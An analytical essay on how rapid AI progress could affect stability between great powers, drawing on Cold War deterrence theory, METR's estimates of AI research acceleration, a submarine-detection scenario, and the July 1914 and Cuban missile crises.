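# Rapid AI Progress and the Stability of Relations Between Great Powers

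## Why new technology can unsettle rival states

Great powers are the few states strong enough to threaten one another's survival. New technologies such as railways, battleships, bombers and nuclear missiles each changed what one government could do to another, and how quickly. Such changes can make war between rivals more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide in an emergency, making a rival's strength harder to judge, or raising the fear that the rival will soon be stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect all three effects from a race between the United States and China to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

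Most of the theory is older than the technology. It comes from the Cold War nuclear stand-off and from later work on why wars happen at all.

### States without a common authority

Governments that distrust each other have no equivalent of a country's police and courts to turn to. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from this absence, which scholars call anarchy. Even a government that is content with what it has cannot count on its neighbours staying content, because leaders change, opportunities arise, and no cabinet can bind its successors. So governments watch each other's strength as well as each other's declared intentions, since a less friendly future leadership would inherit that strength.

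The result is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe. A navy built to protect one country's shipping, for example, can also cut off another's. Jervis's example is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was partly right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British fleet already put German colonies and trade at risk, whether or not Britain intended it.

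How severe the security dilemma is depends partly on technology. Jervis argued that it eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. It also eases when a state could survive a misjudgement, because a country that could withstand a surprise attack does not need to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. American officials disagreed about how much margin for error their country had when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the country could safely tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that letting the Soviet Union build the bomb first made catastrophe all but certain.

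AI fits poorly with Jervis's second condition, that states can tell defence from attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can strengthen cyber defences, but it is also a potent tool for breaking them. A state that sees a rival acquire such a system therefore learns little about how the rival intends to use it.

### Stability between two nuclear states

Suppose two states, A and B, each have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, but B keeps all its weapons at a few airfields that A could hit without warning. In a crisis, B's commanders would feel pressure to launch before their weapons were destroyed. A's leaders, knowing this, would have a reason to strike first. If both states instead moved their weapons onto submarines that the other could not find, striking first would not prevent retaliation. Each side could also wait without losing its weapons, so it would have time to check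 an odd radar signal.

In the second arrangement, both states have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This produces strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War remains possible, but a state would have to choose it deliberately rather than stumble into it for fear of acting too late.

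Large arsenals do not guarantee this condition, contrary to the common belief that Wohlstetter (1958) attacked in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He rejected a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Even if the bombers were dispersed and heavily sheltered, he answered, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack was about one in a million. He wrote that a retaliatory force must do six things: run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets.

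Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. He also showed that more weapons can sometimes mean more stability. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and that the defender needs 100 left over to inflict unacceptable punishment. To leave fewer than that, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a defender with 200, more than 800 against one with 400, and more than 2,400 against one with 800. So when both sides have many missiles, neither has to panic about falling slightly behind. Schelling thought the calculation far too simple to justify an arms race, but it shows why counting weapons is a poor guide to danger.

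Wohlstetter's list still helps show where a new technology could do harm. Better sensors, with AI to process their data, might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers. A cyberattack might block the order to retaliate, and improved missile defences might stop any surviving missiles. Failure at any one of these hurdles is enough to weaken deterrence. These outcomes are uncertain because the threatened state can also adapt, by hiding its forces better or protecting its communications.

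The term "strategic stability" has no agreed meaning. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), governments often use it without defining it, and its broadest definition covers any region where states live in harmony. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that the people who developed the idea did not always want stability. In 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Schelling advised President Kennedy that the purpose of any nuclear use should be to raise the risk facing the Soviet leadership. The United States had promised to defend distant allies, and it could hardly do so while also persuading the Soviet Union that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Gavin's history is a reason not to assume that rivals will always choose stability when they can get it, since a government may prefer leverage.

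### Pre-emptive attack and preventive war

Leaders launch a pre-emptive attack because they believe the enemy is about to strike. They start a preventive war now to avoid fighting later from a weaker position. The fears behind the two are different, although people tend to confuse them in everyday speech, and a technology can increase one fear without affecting the other.

Schelling illustrates pre-emption with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he suspects that the other is about to shoot in self-defence. To test whether such suspicions feed on themselves, Schelling assigned each side a value of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a war in which both attack, and minus 0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. He also assumed a known probability that each side attacks anyway,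 through error or irrationality. When that probability is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these values, attacking becomes the better choice above 50 per cent.

When both players are calculating, the chain of "he thinks that I think" does not make either more likely to shoot. One of them shoots only if the basic danger is large enough by itself. Schelling found a true spiral only when he assumed that players act on nerves instead of calculation, so that each man's fright made him more likely to fire, which frightened the other. How much one worries about pre-emption therefore depends a good deal on how one expects leaders to behave under strain.

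States can start preventive wars without such an emergency. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) judged preventive motives more common in history than pre-emptive ones, and cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, they worried about that military advantage only late in the crisis. Fearon concluded that first-strike advantages mostly aggravate disputes that have other causes.

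### Why rivals do not settle beforehand

Fearon's article is best known for the puzzle of why rivals go to war when they could settle. If two governments are quarrelling over a province and both can guess roughly how a war would divide it, they could agree to that division now and avoid the deaths and expense. Even a government that expects to gain more from the war than it would lose would do better to get the same gains without fighting.

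Fearon found two main explanations for why states fight when both would have preferred a bargain. More familiar explanations, such as the lack of a world authority to stop wars and the suspicion and arms races that the security dilemma breeds, do not show what prevented the bargain. Fearon's first explanation is hidden information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff or conceal, so talking may not reveal what each side would accept. The second is the commitment problem, which is a state's inability to bind itself not to exploit strength it will have later. A rising state has every reason to offer generous terms while it is weak, but its rival has little reason to believe they will last.

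Fearon also considered the possibility that some stakes cannot be divided, but found it less convincing because governments can usually trade one issue against another or pay compensation. His argument covers only rational leaders who act for their country as a whole. It excludes leaders who misjudge the losses from war and those who leave other people to bear them, although he thought the second group very important in practice.

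People who study new weapons have criticised the restriction to rational leaders. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a collection of essays by security scholars, argues that findings from psychology and behavioural economics have made the assumption of rationality untenable. New technologies seem to shorten the time for decisions and push people towards mental shortcuts, and neither is likely to help leaders choose rationally, especially those who are under stress, old or in poor mental health. This criticism is fair for crises, but it weakens Fearon's account of slow rivalries less, because governments in those rivalries have years to calculate and may still find no bargain they can trust.

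### Minutes and years

Technology affects rival states both in crises, which last days or weeks, and in competition, which lasts years. In a crisis, leaders may have only minutes to make the gravest decisions. In the longer competition, governments fund research, build forces and watch the balance of power between them shift.

Decision time is the time leaders have between learning of a threat and having to act on it. When they have less of it in a crisis, they are more tempted to strike first, more likely to make snap judgements, and less able to check whether the threat is real. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI could shorten decision time even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing too fast to make a reasoned choice about their nuclear forces. They might then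 adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed.

Fear of a power shift, a change in relative strength that alters what each side could gain by war, arises during long-term competition and can lead to preventive war. AI might blur the line between competition and crisis. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. Progress could then move quickly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. A power shift that once took decades might happen within months, and leaders would have to make long-term strategic decisions as quickly as they would in an emergency. The speed of this process is uncertain, and sceptics answer that new ideas must still go through procurement and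 production before they have any effect.

During a crisis, a state may not know whether a rival could disarm it immediately, and over the years it may not know how far the rival's capabilities have advanced. AI makes this uncertainty harder to resolve than it was with missiles or aircraft, which analysts could at least count.

How governments act in the slow competition also affects how dangerous the fast crisis will be. Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their second-strike forces to be more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed, because they have more reason to take risks with automation. He concedes that there is almost no evidence yet, since armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. He also sees reasons for calm, because commanders want reliable equipment and political leaders dislike giving up control over escalation.

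Some new technology gives leaders more time. The introduction to the essay collection lists satellites that let officials follow a crisis as it develops, AI that helps analysts pick real signals out of the noise, and accurate conventional weapons that offer an alternative to nuclear ones. The contributors are nonetheless pessimistic about the short to medium term.

### The rivalry between the United States and China

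American companies lead in AI and Chinese companies follow closely, but estimates of the gap differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the most capable models. Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent. These percentages cannot be converted into months, and a narrow average gap can hide a wide one in areas that matter for security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study by British and American government evaluators, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese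 model, was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the most recent leading models. The US government openly treats the contest as a security matter. It restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it has told CAISI, according to NIST, the US standards agency, to assess "adversary AI systems". In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The chip restrictions give the Chinese government reason enough to see AI as a security matter too, since a rival is deliberately withholding something its industry needs. Both governments also accepted that AI affects nuclear security when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues judge, however, that China does not yet appear bent on racing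 to superintelligence.

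## How fast AI moves compared with defence planning and diplomacy

Governments order submarines, negotiate treaties and set budgets assuming that technology will keep changing at about its usual pace. If AI changes much faster, or makes other technologies change faster, their plans may be out of date before they can carry them out.

### The pace of AI research

The most detailed outside study of this pace comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice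 as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

That estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, as an explanation, as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

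Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the missing material includes the reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public case for a doubling therefore rests on one index at one company, and the figure of 1.4 is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has sped up as much. There is some evidence of acceleration elsewhere.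 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures in April.

METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It times human experts on each task, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

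According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon on METR's earlier chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. METR published a new version in November, with much longer tasks, and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The rate of doubling seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. What a doubling means is less clear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

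### The timetables of governments

The US Navy began studying its Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles, in the late 2000s. It ordered the first in 2020 and plans to build twelve. Each has a service life of 42 years, so the last should retire in the 2080s, about three-quarters of a century after the first studies.

Treaties take less time, but how long they take varies widely. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in June 1982 and signed it in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. Its successor, New START, took only 21 months from the first round of talks in 2009 to entry into force in 2011, partly because the negotiators could build on the earlier treaty. The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before the fiscal year in which it can spend the money, and it plans its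 spending five years ahead. China's government also plans in five-year periods, and the current one runs from 2026 to 2030.

AI could nevertheless change a great deal in the two years the Pentagon takes to prepare a budget. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 64-fold in that time, from a day's work when planning began to about three months' work when the money arrived. Nobody can project this trend over a period as long as the nine years of the START I talks, over which it would multiply the horizon by more than a hundred million. Negotiators trying to limit AI would face a related difficulty, because the technology would have changed several times before they signed an agreement.

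These durations are typical of peacetime, and governments can move faster when they are frightened. The Manhattan Project produced a usable bomb in about three years. AI companies do not always keep up with their own products either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

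### A century of undersea sensing by 2040

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, use the Columbia-class submarines to show how AI could outpace defence planning. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a hundred years of progress at the old rate, so sensors in 2040 would be as advanced as planners had expected for 2130. Pruet and colleagues put that date fifty years after the end of the last submarine's planned life, which implies that it would retire in about 2080. In 2040, the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

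The same calculation works for any speed-up. If sensing advances *s* times faster from 2030, then by year *t* it reaches the level once expected in 2030 + *s* × (*t* − 2030).

| Speed-up from 2030 | Years of ordinary progress by 2040 | Year in which the sensors expected in 2080 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2080 |
| 2 times | 20 | 2055 |
| 3 times | 30 | 2047 |
| 5 times | 50 | 2040 |
| 10 times | 100 | 2035 |

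The worry remains even if progress becomes only twice as fast, rather than ten times. Sensors otherwise expected in 2080 would then arrive in 2055, when the newest submarines would still have most of their working lives ahead of them. This calculation covers only the pace of research, not whether any sensor could reliably find a submarine in the open ocean.

Pruet and colleagues offer the scenario as an illustration and do not predict dates. They mention early work on using AI to discover superconductors, which could make magnetic detectors more practical at sea, but they report no confirmed breakthrough. They also acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to forecast it.

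### The argument for a tenfold speed-up

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that, unless people agree to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion.

Their argument depends on the supply of research labour. The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows many times over. As long as AI does little of the world's research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI does as much as people do, the total grows nearly as fast as AI's contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second and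 to about 1,100 in the third.

In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey's estimate was an even chance of AI reaching that level by 2047, though more recent estimates are much earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, aims to achieve 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science in 25 years.

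Results do not rise in proportion to labour, however, and the evidence from Anthropic shows how large the gap may be. Cotra worked backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much labour it would require. A model's overall capability depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so for better methods alone to double the pace of progress, researchers must find them about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, in which case the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour when experiments stay fixed. Labour must then rise to roughly four to nine times its original level. Cotra raised the final estimate to about ten times because the easier ideas get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

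By this estimate, doubling the pace of AI progress took roughly ten times the research labour. If the same square root applies to undersea sensing, making discoveries ten times faster with no extra experiments would take a hundred times the labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reasonably reply that AI labour may well grow a hundredfold. Work that simply takes time is harder to get round. If a new sensor needs eight years of design and analysis followed by two years of sea trials and manufacture, and AI cut the eight years to nothing, the project would still take two years, a fivefold speed-up. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the work that nobody can hurry takes up a tenth of the schedule or less. Simulation and parallel trials might shrink that share, but I know of no reason to expect experiments at sea to be as easy to run as experiments in a data centre.

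### The case for slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. In an earlier passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that AI might even slow science down, because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it.

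Armed forces have particular trouble absorbing new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Besides buying the technology, commanders have to change their doctrine, train people and learn when to trust the equipment. Pruet and colleagues note that factories at first used electricity as a straight replacement for their central source of mechanical power, and suggest that today's users may be making the same mistake with AI.

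This seems to me the stronger position on anything a navy has to build. A network of sensors across an ocean needs factories, ships, cables and crews, however good its design. The argument is weaker for software. A better method of processing signals could be installed on existing sensors within weeks, and a new way of breaking into a communications system doesn't depend on shipbuilding.

Slow adoption affects defenders too, so it is less reassuring than it first appears. A navy that takes decades to replace a submarine will struggle to respond to a rival's discovery, even if the rival needs ten years to exploit it. Stability depends on whether the threatened state can adapt before the rival turns its discovery into a working weapon.

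### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both camps can accept METR's findings about Anthropic, but they disagree about how far progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work where success is slow or hard to judge. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), offers some early evidence. Newsroom America reports that the evaluators asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now this favours the view that progress will be slower, since a research programme depends on somebody choosing worthwhile questions. The evidence would count for much less if the next few models could choose such questions.

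A more direct test is whether discoveries are coming faster. METR's *Notes* describe a study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that looks for such a change in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Most work in these three fields happens on computers, so a speed-up should appear there first. A similar count for batteries, alloys or magnetic sensors would be more useful to defence planners. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, discoveries in those fields should start to accelerate soon after software does. Experiments and manufacturing are probably the constraint if those discoveries continue at their old rate while software speeds up.

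Testing Danzig's claim requires different evidence: the time between a first working prototype and the first military unit equipped with it. Defence ministries already hold these dates for past programmes and could compare them with those of programmes that began after AI tools became common. If laboratories are producing prototypes much sooner but units still wait a decade for them, Danzig is right about where the delay lies. But such records take years to build up, and in OpenAI's scenario sensors otherwise expected in 2080 would exist by 2035.

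## Past crises in which leaders ran short of time

Governments have far less time in a crisis than in the contest over new sensors. The standard example is the summer of 1914, when a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a general European war in less than two weeks.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany soon promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it chose to do, and on 7 July ministers in Vienna agreed to send Serbia demands that it would almost certainly refuse. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, the note was more or less ready by 12 July. Vienna held it back for eleven days. According to the historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, this was because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest and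 the French president was about to visit Russia, France's ally. The Austrians wanted him to be at sea when the news broke, so that the two allies could not plan a response face to face.

The Austrian envoy delivered an ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m. on 23 July 1914, giving it 48 hours to answer. Serbia accepted almost all of it, but refused to let Austrian officials take part in the inquiry into Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder. According to an MIT teaching handout, the order to mobilise against Serbia reached the Austrian army command at 9:23 p.m. on 25 July, less than three and a half hours after the deadline.

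Russia regarded itself as Serbia's protector and began early military preparations on 26 July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia two days later. On 29 July Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. Russian generals objected that they had no plan for this and that improvising one would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. At 6 p.m. on 30 July the Russian government ordered the whole army to mobilise.

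*The month that changed the world* (Martel, 2014) follows the events of 31 July 1914 almost hour by hour. At 3:30 p.m. the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, instructed his ambassador in St Petersburg to give Russia twelve hours to stop all war measures. That evening the ambassador begged Tsar Nicholas II to halt the mobilisation, but the tsar replied that this was no longer technically possible. The ambassador presented the ultimatum late that night, and it expired at noon the next day. Germany also gave France 18 hours to say whether it would stay neutral. If France agreed, which was unlikely, it was to hand over two fortresses as a pledge.

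On 1 August Germany ordered its own mobilisation and declared war on Russia. The same afternoon Kaiser Wilhelm II heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might stay neutral if Germany left France alone. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east instead. Moltke answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". Wilhelm still held up the march into Luxembourg for several hours, although a first detachment had already crossed the border. Late that evening King George V made clear by telegram that the ambassador had misunderstood the British position, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops invaded Belgium.

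### Trains, reservists and the fear of losing a day

Most of the men European armies planned to use were reservists, civilians who had already done their military service. When a government mobilised, these men reported to depots, collected rifles and joined their regiments, then boarded trains to the frontier on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* puts the French requirement at between 5,000 and 8,000 trains, and civilian rail schedules stopped while they ran. An army could multiply its strength in two weeks this way, but the plan was hard to change halfway through because the men, guns, horses and food for a single division travelled on many different trains.

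If one side started mobilising three days early, it would have more men at the frontier for those three days. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost ten to twelve miles of French territory. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collected many such statements and concluded that leaders thought a lead of one to three days mattered. He estimated that a secret start could give a lead of at most about two to four days, because governments noticed most of their rivals' secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded in a day or two. Some officials were calmer. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could safely mobilise two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish sooner.

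Germany's war plan made delay more dangerous for Germany than for anyone else. The German army expected to defeat France in about six weeks, before slow-moving Russia was ready, so each extra day Russia had to prepare left Germany less time to defeat France. The plan also depended on taking the Belgian city of Liège, with its railway bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it, so German troops had to attack as soon as mobilisation began. Van Evera reports that the planners kept this requirement so secret that even Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not know about it.

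Armies other than Germany's could mobilise and wait. On the afternoon of 31 July 1914, the Austrian chief of staff telephoned Berlin to say that his country was mobilising against Russia only as a precaution. The two armies could face each other across the border without fighting. According to Martel, this prospect terrified Moltke, the German chief of staff. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind its own border to prevent an accidental clash, partly because it wanted Britain to see Germany as the aggressor. A government with a political reason to slow down could find a way to do so, even at some military disadvantage.

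### What the telegraph changed

Before the telegraph, a message from Vienna to St Petersburg took days by courier, and ambassadors had to negotiate largely on their own judgement. By 1914 a foreign minister could send a demand across Europe in hours, so he could give the other government only hours to reply. Ambassadors waited for instructions, while clerks at both ends spent much of the day encoding and decoding messages. Some telegrams were out of date by the time anyone read them.

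Telegrams could also delay mobilisation. On the evening of 29 July officers in St Petersburg were about to wire the order for full mobilisation to the whole empire when Nicholas cancelled it, because he had just received a conciliatory telegram from Wilhelm. He allowed only the partial mobilisation, and his ministers and generals needed most of the next day to change his mind. On 1 August Wilhelm received a telegram that gave him false hope of British neutrality, and within hours he received another that corrected it.

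Faster messages did not help cabinets agree on what to say. On the morning of 31 July 1914, only two British ministers favoured intervention, so Grey, the foreign secretary, could not with any certainty promise France support or threaten Germany. He did offer by telegram that day to back any reasonable German proposal, and to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they refused it. The historian Luigi Albertini thought Berlin had probably learned of Russia's full mobilisation before Grey even drafted the telegram.

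### Did the timetables cause the war?

In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that statesmen in 1914 had meant only to threaten each other, but their railway plans left them no way to stop.

Van Evera examines the beliefs of the people who drew up the timetables. Machine guns, barbed wire, faster-firing rifles and railways had strengthened the defender, yet generals and politicians across Europe were convinced that the attacker would win quickly. He calls this conviction the cult of the offensive. One of his examples is the argument by Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man fires ten times a minute, the margin rises to 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves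 out the open ground that attackers must cross while defenders shoot from trenches.

In a 1984 essay in the same issue of the journal, Jack Snyder traced the offensive plans to the armies' own interests. Attacking could bring general staffs more prestige, larger forces and greater freedom from civilian interference. It also simplified planning, since the attacker chooses where to fight.

Van Evera argues that a lead of two days would not have frightened leaders if they had understood how strong the defence was. He calls the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure". He also thinks that people exaggerate the importance of Russia's inflexible plans, because Germany had apparently decided to attack after learning of the partial mobilisation. Several historians suspect that Russian and German officers overstated the difficulty of changing their plans. If so, Moltke was partly giving his opinion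 of what Germany ought to do when he told the Kaiser that the plan could not be changed.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that leaders lost control of events in 1914. His essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) notes that Russia tried to hide its preparations in late July, which suggests that its leaders knew how provocative they were. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, kept to a hard line because he thought Russia was bluffing. He changed course only when he heard of Russia's partial mobilisation, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he told Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated solution. Partial mobilisation had thus made Germany take negotiation seriously. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's full mobilisation then cut off talks that might have succeeded, but he objects to treating diplomacy as a separate process that the generals interrupted.

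Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, thinks the order of the mobilisations hardly matters. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement because it expected Russia to grow too strong to defeat.

The evidence that haste caused the war is weakest for Vienna. Ministers there had more than three weeks to deliberate in private, and Mombauer writes that they considered a purely diplomatic victory worthless. Vienna gave Serbia a short deadline so that the other powers would have less time to object, and a German diplomat explained at the time that Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July to forestall mediation. The evidence is stronger for Berlin on 30 July, when the chancellor had changed his mind and Grey was about to make a better offer. A few more days might have kept the war local, though Moltke would still have pressed for an attack.

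### Cuba, October 1962

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) brought the story of the unstoppable timetables to a wide audience, including President Kennedy. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy told his brother Robert that he did not want anyone to write a similar book about the crisis.

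On 16 October, aides showed Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Soviet government did not know he had seen them, so he could discuss his response in secret until he announced the discovery on 22 October. On the first day, he and his advisers mostly discussed air strikes, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly destroy at least the missiles. Objections built up during the week. The air force could not promise to hit every missile. A strike would kill Soviet soldiers and might lead the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to move against West Berlin. Robert Kennedy disliked how much a strike would resemble Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor.

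Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had raised the idea of a naval blockade on the first day, and by 20 October Kennedy preferred it. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to turn his ships round, and Kennedy could still order an air strike later. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev had his answer read out on Moscow radio because diplomatic telegrams were taking too long.

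In December 1962, Kennedy said that he would probably have chosen less prudently in the Cuban missile crisis if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. His recordings of many of the meetings support this. But the delay also gave Soviet crews more time to work, and American analysts believed that some missiles were ready to fire by the time he told the public about them.

Having more time to think did not make everyone cautious. After a week of deliberation in the Cuban missile crisis, the American military chiefs still recommended an air strike, and in 1914 ministers in Vienna spent three weeks privately planning a war. The extra days mattered in Washington because Kennedy was looking for an alternative to an attack.

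### False warnings of nuclear attack

A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps ten minutes. Officers had to detect the launch, check it and reach the president within that time. Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, recalled in his memoirs that this left the president three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

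On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at the bomber command in Nebraska all showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board. The air force later built a separate site for running tests.

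In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at the bomber command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the displays in different command posts disagreed, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The fault came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a computer chip worth less than a dollar. The warning system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failing chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

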